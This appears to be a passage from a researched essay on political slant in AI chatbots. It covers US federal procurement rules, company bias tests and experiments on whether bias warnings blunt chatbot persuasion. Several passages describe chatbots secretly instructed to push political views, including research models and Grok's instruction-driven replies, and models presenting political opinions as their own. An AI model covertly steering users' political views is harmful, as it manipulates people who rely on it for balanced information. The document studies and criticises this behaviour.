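| The pretraining text leaned one way, and nobody checked | No |
| A web search returned a partisan article | No, although the article's publisher intended the slant |

The truth-seeking principle applies whatever the developer intended, so it would cover an accidental slant that made an answer false. But an answer can leave out one side's values and still be accurate in every sentence. The only other ground for objecting to such an answer would be the rule against manipulating responses. "Manipulate" usually implies a purpose, but its subject in the rule is the model. A government lawyer could argue that the rule covers any slant, and a vendor's lawyer that it covers only deliberate slant.

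The order also treats openness as a partial remedy. Vendors must be transparent about ideological judgments, and the order directs officials to let them do this by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A developer might therefore be able to sell a model with an openly political instruction, though the requirement for nonpartisan tools suggests otherwise.

### What vendors have to disclose

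The detailed rules followed in December 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies what to request from vendors. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies.

Agencies must always request four things: the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about outputs that violate the principles. The summary often covers training, known risks and test scores. Agencies that want more can ask about:

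- system prompts, particularly how they tell the model to handle questions where information is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the outputs that safety filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests
- training that took place abroad, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators
- changes made by a company that resells someone else's model

A hidden political instruction would show up in the system prompt, so these disclosures could confirm or weaken the design explanation in some cases. They are less useful for tracing an inherited slant. Much of the ordinary left lean probably comes from the training text and the guidelines that raters follow, but the list doesn't specifically mention those guidelines or the political balance of the text.

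Vought created a way for a vendor to lose its contract over an unplanned slant, but only if the agency counts such a slant as a violation of the principles. Agencies must let their employees report outputs that violate the principles, and may terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct the problem. Once an agency has reported a slant, the vendor can no longer claim it didn't know, though it can still say the slant was unplanned.

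Hickok (2026) objected on the legal site Lawfare that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts. Vought told agencies to add the new terms to those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

### How agencies applied the rules in 2026

Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then spent months rewriting a standard contract clause. The proposed clause required contractors to ensure that models were "truthful, neutral, and nonpartisan", according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility.

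The industry got much of what it wanted. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. They have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

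GSA now in effect asks how careful the developer was and how the model answers, instead of what the developer intended. In the path model of blame, a failure to make reasonable efforts belongs on the unintentional path. The new wording is also easier to apply, because an agency can test a model but can't readily find out what its developer wanted.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted in Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), said the changes reflected how "unworkable" the earlier requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worried that officials might call any content they disliked ideological.

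The clause took effect on 19 October. The next day, a Pentagon official sent purchasing staff templates for enforcing the original principles and reminded them that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A company might therefore have to promise one agency that it had made reasonable efforts and another that it had not deliberately encoded any ideology.

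These rules apply only to what the government buys, so they do not directly cover the versions most people use. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace.

### What campaigners and politicians allege

Conservative campaigners generally agree that chatbots lean left but disagree about why. Schneider, the critic who told Fox News that AI should not be a political weapon, alleges that the slant is deliberate. He also called every chatbot company except xAI a "black box", which weakens his case, because outsiders who can't see how a model produces its answers have to infer an agenda from those answers or from executives' party ties.

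MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign run by the conservative Media Research Center, publicised a study by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank. AEI found that chatbots rated left-leaning think tanks above right-leaning ones, by 4.4 to 3 for research quality and 3.8 to 2.8 for moral integrity. AEI had a stake in the subject because it was one of the think tanks rated and feared that such ratings would affect funding.

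AEI said the bias was in the models' behaviour and did not accuse any individual company of a plot, but the campaign's headline described AI chatbots as "now targeting" the right. Pointing to the models' behaviour also explains little, since either training text or developers' choices could have produced it.

Some critics warn about slant without naming a cause. A critic named Burtell told Fox News that "AI is persuasive and it also leans left," a warning about the effect on people's beliefs that would apply whether the slant was planned or accidental.

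Musk portrayed Google and OpenAI as having taken a "woke" path, but blamed training data when Grok's answers displeased him.

Liberals, by contrast, worry mainly about what companies might do next. Brookings describes their alarm at how close AI executives have come to the Trump administration, though it accepts that chatbots have skewed liberal, "sometimes deliberately so". The executive order also made Democrats fear that companies would tilt their models to the right, according to the Washington Post's report on its test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Liberals too suspect companies of acting deliberately, but to win favour and contracts.

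There is little sign so far that the political slant of most chatbots has changed. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. The Post's test in June 2026, almost a year after the order, still found mostly left-leaning answers.

Joe Biden and Donald Trump have given the public different accounts of bias in AI. Biden's order, quoted in a separate Brookings article on Trump's later orders, warned that irresponsibly deployed AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". That account is largely about inherited bias, and it faults developers for carelessness. Trump called Biden's focus on equity "toxic" ideology and blamed the problem on attempts to correct inherited bias. The Gemini episode gives some support to both accounts.

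### What the companies measured

In October 2025, three months after the order, OpenAI published its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The test has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A neutral prompt about the Mexican border asked what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. A charged conservative prompt said the country was being invaded and asked why the military wasn't being used.

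Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts affected them more than charged conservative ones.

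OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to one in a hundred of those. The figure also depends on OpenAI's own definition of objectivity, and the test left out answers that rely on web search.

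Anthropic published its test a month later. Fortune (2025) noted that the company was highlighting its neutrality just as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts, each making the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly for even-handedness.

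Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic considered these differences very small. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic tested its own models with their system prompt, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample instead, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. However, both models could be missing the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

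A model can do well on paired requests and still lean when the user takes no side. It might write equally good essays for and against the death penalty, then give only the case for abolition when someone asks what the government should do. This is one reason Anthropic's high scores and the Post's finding that 43% of Claude's answers gave only left-leaning arguments can both be accurate. The Post also tested a later model and limited its answers to 30 words.

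In the government's rules, Vought lists vendors' bias evaluations, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts, among the evidence that agencies may request. A company's test of itself can therefore also help it win a federal contract.

### What the companies concede about their own control

Three companies gave similar replies to the Post's results. Google's spokesperson said that Gemini "is designed to provide balanced responses", Anthropic's said "we train Claude to treat different political viewpoints equally", and OpenAI's said that ChatGPT was built "to be objective by default". Google and OpenAI added that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic added that the test did not reflect how most people use its products. SpaceX, DeepSeek and Gab did not respond.

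In these replies, the companies deny that anyone wanted a slant, but they also imply that they can control it, since they can't take credit for making answers balanced and also claim to have no influence over them. Anthropic reports that its system prompt can make "a substantial difference", and OpenAI reports that its newer models are less biased. Under the path model, blame for an unintentional harm requires the foresight and the capacity to prevent it, and a company that tests for slant and knows how to reduce it has both.

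Companies do not fully control a chatbot's slant. Anthropic calls its system prompt "not a foolproof method", and even the executive order tells officials to allow for technical limits. People might reasonably blame a company for doing nothing about a slant, but not for failing to remove all of it. Businesses that build on Claude can also configure it to reflect their own values, in which case they may be responsible for the slant.

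Anthropic's account is also relevant to the own-view explanation, because the company trains Claude towards traits written in the first person. One describes a model that is "generally happy to offer opinions or views" but doesn't think it appropriate to do so on subjects like abortion. A user who gets a reply like this could easily conclude that Claude has a view on abortion and is politely withholding it. The reply would be weak evidence of such a view, since Anthropic trained the model to talk this way. OpenAI found that one of the most common forms of bias was the model presenting political opinions as its own.

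### Does a slant prove intent?

Many accusations assume that a company whose chatbot leans left must have wanted it to. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how often a slant appears when nobody wants one.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 want a left-leaning chatbot and 18 of them succeed. If only 8 of the other 80 produced one by accident, 18 of the 26 left-leaning chatbots (69%) would be deliberate. If 64 of those 80 did, only 18 of 82 (22%) would be deliberate, so a chatbot's lean would tell an observer almost nothing about what its developer wanted.

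These numbers are invented, but reality seems closer to the second case. Arya and Grok both leaned left in the Post's test despite their owners' politics. However, Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that a third of Grok's answers gave only right-leaning arguments. Executives' party ties are a poor guide to a chatbot's slant for the same reason.

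None of this rules out that a particular company slanted its chatbot deliberately. A written instruction, as in Grok's "white genocide" replies, or a sudden change in a chatbot's answers on one subject would be stronger evidence of intent.

### Does a lack of intent prove neutrality?

A chatbot can be slanted even if its maker wanted it to be balanced, but companies that respond to a measurement of slant by describing their aims invite the public to infer balance from good intentions. OpenAI and Google describe almost the same goal, yet in the Post's results OpenAI's model gave the largest share of one-sided answers and Google's Gemini the smallest. Even if both companies were sincere, users could not have learned from those goals which chatbot was more balanced.

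The executive order has a similar weakness. A vendor could truthfully certify that it had not deliberately encoded any ideology and still deliver a model whose answers favor one side of most disputes. GSA's plan to test outputs deals with this better, if officials can specify what they are testing for.

Neutrality may take more deliberate design than slant does. Gemini came closest to presenting both sides, and Google says it designed the model to do so. That design also involved political choices. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for using the military to conquer new territory for resources. Schaul notes that many scholars consider a middle position to be a position too, one that tends to benefit the stronger side.

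## Does it matter which explanation people believe?

Politicians often call chatbots' slant deliberate, while companies imply that any slant is accidental. This disagreement would matter in practice if people who believed one account trusted a chatbot less, or argued with it more, than people who believed the other. Experiments show that people are harder to persuade after reading that a chatbot leans against their party. They haven't yet shown that the cause of the slant makes any difference.

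### Skewed data and Sam Altman's donations

The most relevant experiment is in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In December 2025 and January 2026, the political scientists Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject. The beliefs included that tax cuts pay for themselves and that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. Over three rounds, ChatGPT tried to talk each participant out of the belief, under instructions to be persuasive but not to invent evidence.

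The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four screens to look at first:

- The control group saw only a request to wait.
- A second group read a general notice that no system is perfectly neutral and that developers try to reduce bias.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read about material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, and Democrats about material from cable news, X and conservative websites.
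- A fourth group read a stronger version of the data warning, plus facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

All the facts about Altman were true, so the same executive could provide evidence of a motive for slant in either direction.

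Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation.

| What participants read first | Average change in agreement | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.20 | |
| General notice about bias | Close to the control group's | None detectable |
| Data skewed against their party | −0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| Skewed data plus Altman's politics | −0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

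ChatGPT remained persuasive even after the strongest warning. Of the participants who saw that warning, 22.1% gave up the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 34.4% of the control group.

The strongest warning also made people argue more with ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured this by having an AI model compare pairs of transcripts and choose the more argumentative participant in each. People who had read the warning also wrote more, and there was little sign that they had stopped engaging or simply dismissed what ChatGPT wrote.

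People who were warned also found the arguments less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and were less inclined to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20. Their trust in chatbots as a source of reliable information fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 46th percentile of an unwarned group.

Resistance wasn't necessarily good here. ChatGPT's arguments supported the consensus among economists, so the warnings left more people believing something that most economists think is wrong.

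### Did the company's politics add anything?

The effects of the two partisan warnings differed by 0.07 points on the scale from 0 to 4, less than the statistical uncertainty in either estimate. Adding the company's politics to the data explanation therefore changed little, if anything.

The results don't show whether people care if a slant comes from data or from a company, because no group read about Altman's politics alone. That information might have reduced persuasion by 25% by itself but added little for people already made wary by the data warning. It might also have had no effect.

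The strongest warning didn't really give the design explanation either. Participants read about a possible motive, but at the end Republicans read that ChatGPT might "inadvertently" reflect progressive ideas, and Democrats read that it might "unknowingly" perpetuate conservative biases.

The wording of the data warning changed too. The milder version said that skewed data "may cause" slanted answers, and the stronger version said that it "causes" them. Any small extra effect could have come from this firmer claim.

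Participants may also have drawn their own conclusions about the cause. Someone who read about skewed data could have assumed OpenAI chose it on purpose, while someone who read about Altman could have doubted that he influenced the model's answers. The researchers later asked participants which way ChatGPT leaned, but not why, so the results don't show which explanation anyone believed.

### A warning about motives

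The general notice may have failed because it was reassuring. Participants read that the companies use various techniques to reduce bias, which gave them little reason to be suspicious.

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more worrying message in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants read that language models "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information" and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. The message didn't mention a party, a company or training data. Participants then talked to a model that tried to change their minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political topics.

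Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37–60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference, so people don't have to know the direction of a slant to resist it.

This result hints that suspecting a motive matters more than knowing that a system is imperfect. The message is closer to the design explanation than anything DiGiuseppe and Robison used, because somebody has to write the prompt that tells a model to persuade. But participants weren't told who that might be, and they could also have taken the phrase about models having motives to mean that a model has aims of its own.

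The 48% isn't directly comparable with the 23% for skewed data because the topics, models and measurements differed. Orchinik and Rand also caution that the change in people's answers isn't a pure measure of persuasion. The model nearly always argued against a participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time anyway.

Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be chance. People can apparently become more careful in a political conversation without losing trust in chatbots generally.

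### People who noticed the bias themselves

An earlier experiment seems to show that recognising a chatbot's slant does not protect people from being influenced by it. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans.

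The biased models influenced people in both tasks, often against their own party's usual position. Democrats who consulted the conservative model took an average of 5.7% of the budget from education and added 5.5% to veterans' services. Republicans who consulted the liberal model took 6.6% from public safety and added 5.0% to education.

Afterwards, 54% of people who had used a biased model correctly said it was biased. Their opinions had shifted about as much as those of people who hadn't noticed the bias.

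This is consistent with the experiments with warnings, because people who have read a warning start the conversation suspicious. Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only after both tasks. A participant might have taken in several arguments for covenant marriage before noticing that the model had offered none against it, or might have noticed only when asked. Someone expecting a slant could have looked for the missing arguments from the first reply.

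Those who noticed the bias may also have read more closely, and close readers may absorb more of an argument, which would hide any protection that came from noticing. About half of the biased models also leaned towards the participant's own party. A Democrat who notices that a model is liberal has little reason to resist it, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison told everyone in their partisan groups that the lean was against them.

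The comparison was also small, with about 100 people who noticed the bias and about 85 who didn't. DiGiuseppe and Robison planned for 500 people in each group to detect a 25% reduction in persuasion, so Fisher and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect of that size. They acknowledge that their test may have lacked statistical power and that it shows only a correlation.

More recent work suggests that timing isn't the whole explanation. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots that the researchers had made to lean left or right. Before using a chatbot, participants saw examples of the news outlets it relied on, such as MSNBC and Mother Jones for the left-leaning one and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. These examples gave them a clue to the slant and a version of the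 data explanation for it.

Most participants recognised which way the chatbot leaned, but this made little difference to how much its verdicts changed their trust in headlines. In the first of two experiments, a correct verdict raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. The chatbot's perceived politics mattered mainly when it confirmed a true headline that was awkward for the participant's side. In those cases, trust rose less among participants who saw the chatbot as politically distant.

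Checking a headline leaves less room for slant than arguing about policy, and both chatbots were usually right. Participants may have reasonably judged that a partisan source can still get a fact right. But the chatbots also swayed them when wrong. Trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 points when a chatbot called it false.

Warning people about an AI writing assistant's bias, before or after they used it, didn't reduce its effect on their views in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by the information scientist Mor Naaman and colleagues. They had 2,582 people write about issues such as the death penalty, some of them with an assistant that suggested slanted endings to their sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who used the assistant moved almost half a point towards its position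 on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions.

Perhaps a warning works best when people can argue with the AI. A person talking to ChatGPT can dispute each reply, but a person using a writing assistant is composing their own essay and may not think of the suggestions as arguments. About three-quarters of those who used the assistant found its suggestions reasonable and balanced. The warnings may also have been too bland, since Science News compares one of them to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes.

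Some slants may be too subtle for anyone to look for a cause. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that seemingly neutral chatbots can influence people's views on the US budget by emphasising a value such as fiscal conservatism.

### Does the developer's name change the reaction?

A reader who blames a particular company for slant should react differently to the same answer when they know that the company's chatbot wrote it. Experimenters can test this by keeping the text constant and changing only the label.

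Many labelling studies compare AI with people instead of comparing companies. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), for instance, labelled comments as coming from a human, an AI or a combination of the two. Participants trusted comments labelled as human more than those labelled as AI. That preference could lead people to discount every chatbot's political answers equally, but the study doesn't show whether they would discount OpenAI's more than Google's.

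*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, comes closer to an answer with an experiment on 1,592 Americans. Participants read fact-checks by Grok or by Perplexity, another chatbot that answers questions on X. When they knew which chatbot had written a fact-check, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

People on X seem to choose between the two chatbots in a similar way. Renault and colleagues analyzed 1.67 million fact-check requests from 2025 and found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity.

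The design explanation would account for this if people think Elon Musk has made Grok conservative. But Republicans and Democrats could also disagree about Grok because they like or dislike Musk, or because they have read different news about it. Grok's name brings all of this to mind, so to isolate beliefs about the cause, researchers would have to tell some participants that xAI wanted the slant and others that it didn't.

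### Switching, doubting and arguing

Each explanation suggests a different response to a slanted answer. The table sets out these responses, which are inferences, beside the closest experimental evidence.

| If readers believe | They might | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer wanted the slant | Distrust that company and switch to a rival | Knowing that Grok wrote a fact-check split reactions by party |
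| The model absorbed it from training text | Distrust all chatbots on politics, since they learn from similar text | Warnings about skewed data reduced persuasion |
| The model holds the view itself | Argue with it, or rely on it less | Describing an AI's "values" may have reduced reliance on it |

Someone who thinks only one company is at fault has a reason to switch chatbots, but they might not switch to a more balanced one. When He and colleagues let people choose a fact-checker in their second experiment, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. There was no neutral option, though, and people generally preferred neutral answers in the 2025 study of perceived slant, so participants might have chosen a balanced fact-checker if they could.

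DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning reduced willingness to use ChatGPT about twice as much as it reduced trust in chatbots generally. People may have mostly blamed ChatGPT for the slant, but the two figures aren't a fair comparison because one question was about future use and the other about trust. The researchers didn't ask about Gemini or Claude, so the results don't show whether suspicion of OpenAI spreads to its competitors.

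The closest test of the own-view explanation is *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 people in India and the United States wrote short texts on non-political subjects, such as a favourite food, with suggestions from an AI. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, including how important family, religion and politics were "in its life". The researchers made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions.

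On average, people who saw the chart took 20% less of their text from the AI. Only one of the three groups that saw it differed reliably from the control group, taking 24% of its text from the AI compared with the control group's 36%. But unlike the control group, that group hadn't yet answered questions about its own values when it wrote. In the other two groups, which answered them before writing, the reduction could have been chance.

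People whose values differed more from the AI's also relied on it less, particularly when they differed on social values. If this carries over to politics, a conservative who thinks a chatbot holds liberal views might use less of what it writes. But Gao and colleagues measured how much text people accepted, not whether their opinions changed, and they didn't ask whether participants believed the AI really had values.

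DiGiuseppe and Robison prompted participants to argue back without suggesting that ChatGPT had opinions, even though arguing back seems to fit the own-view explanation best. Participants had read only that ChatGPT leaned against their party, for reasons related to its data and its company. People can evidently argue with a chatbot without any theory about whether it holds a view.

### What a clean test would need

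To find out whether the explanation matters, researchers would have to keep the slant the same and change only its cause. Every group except an unwarned control group could read that an unfamiliar chatbot leans against their party. One of these groups would learn nothing more, and the others would each read one further statement:

- The model picked up the lean from its training text, and nobody at the company intended it.
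- Managers at the company wanted the lean and had staff build it in.
- The model has formed political opinions of its own.
- The company's chief executive supports the other party.

The last statement would add the condition missing from DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment and show whether people infer intent from party ties alone. Using an invented chatbot would keep the reputations of Musk or Altman from affecting the results, though the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that it was made up.

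All participants would then see the same answers. The researchers would ask them what they thought had caused the lean, since some would reject the explanation they had read. The researchers would also measure persuasion, trust in the chatbot and its rivals, and which chatbot people chose to use next.

Such an experiment might have to be very large. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 500 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, but the effects of their two partisan warnings differed by only about 0.05. Detecting a difference a third as large takes about nine times as many people, because the sample needed grows with the square of the precision required. That means 4,500 people per group, or 27,000 for six groups. An experiment with 500 per group could still show whether accusing a company of intent has a much larger effect than blaming its data.
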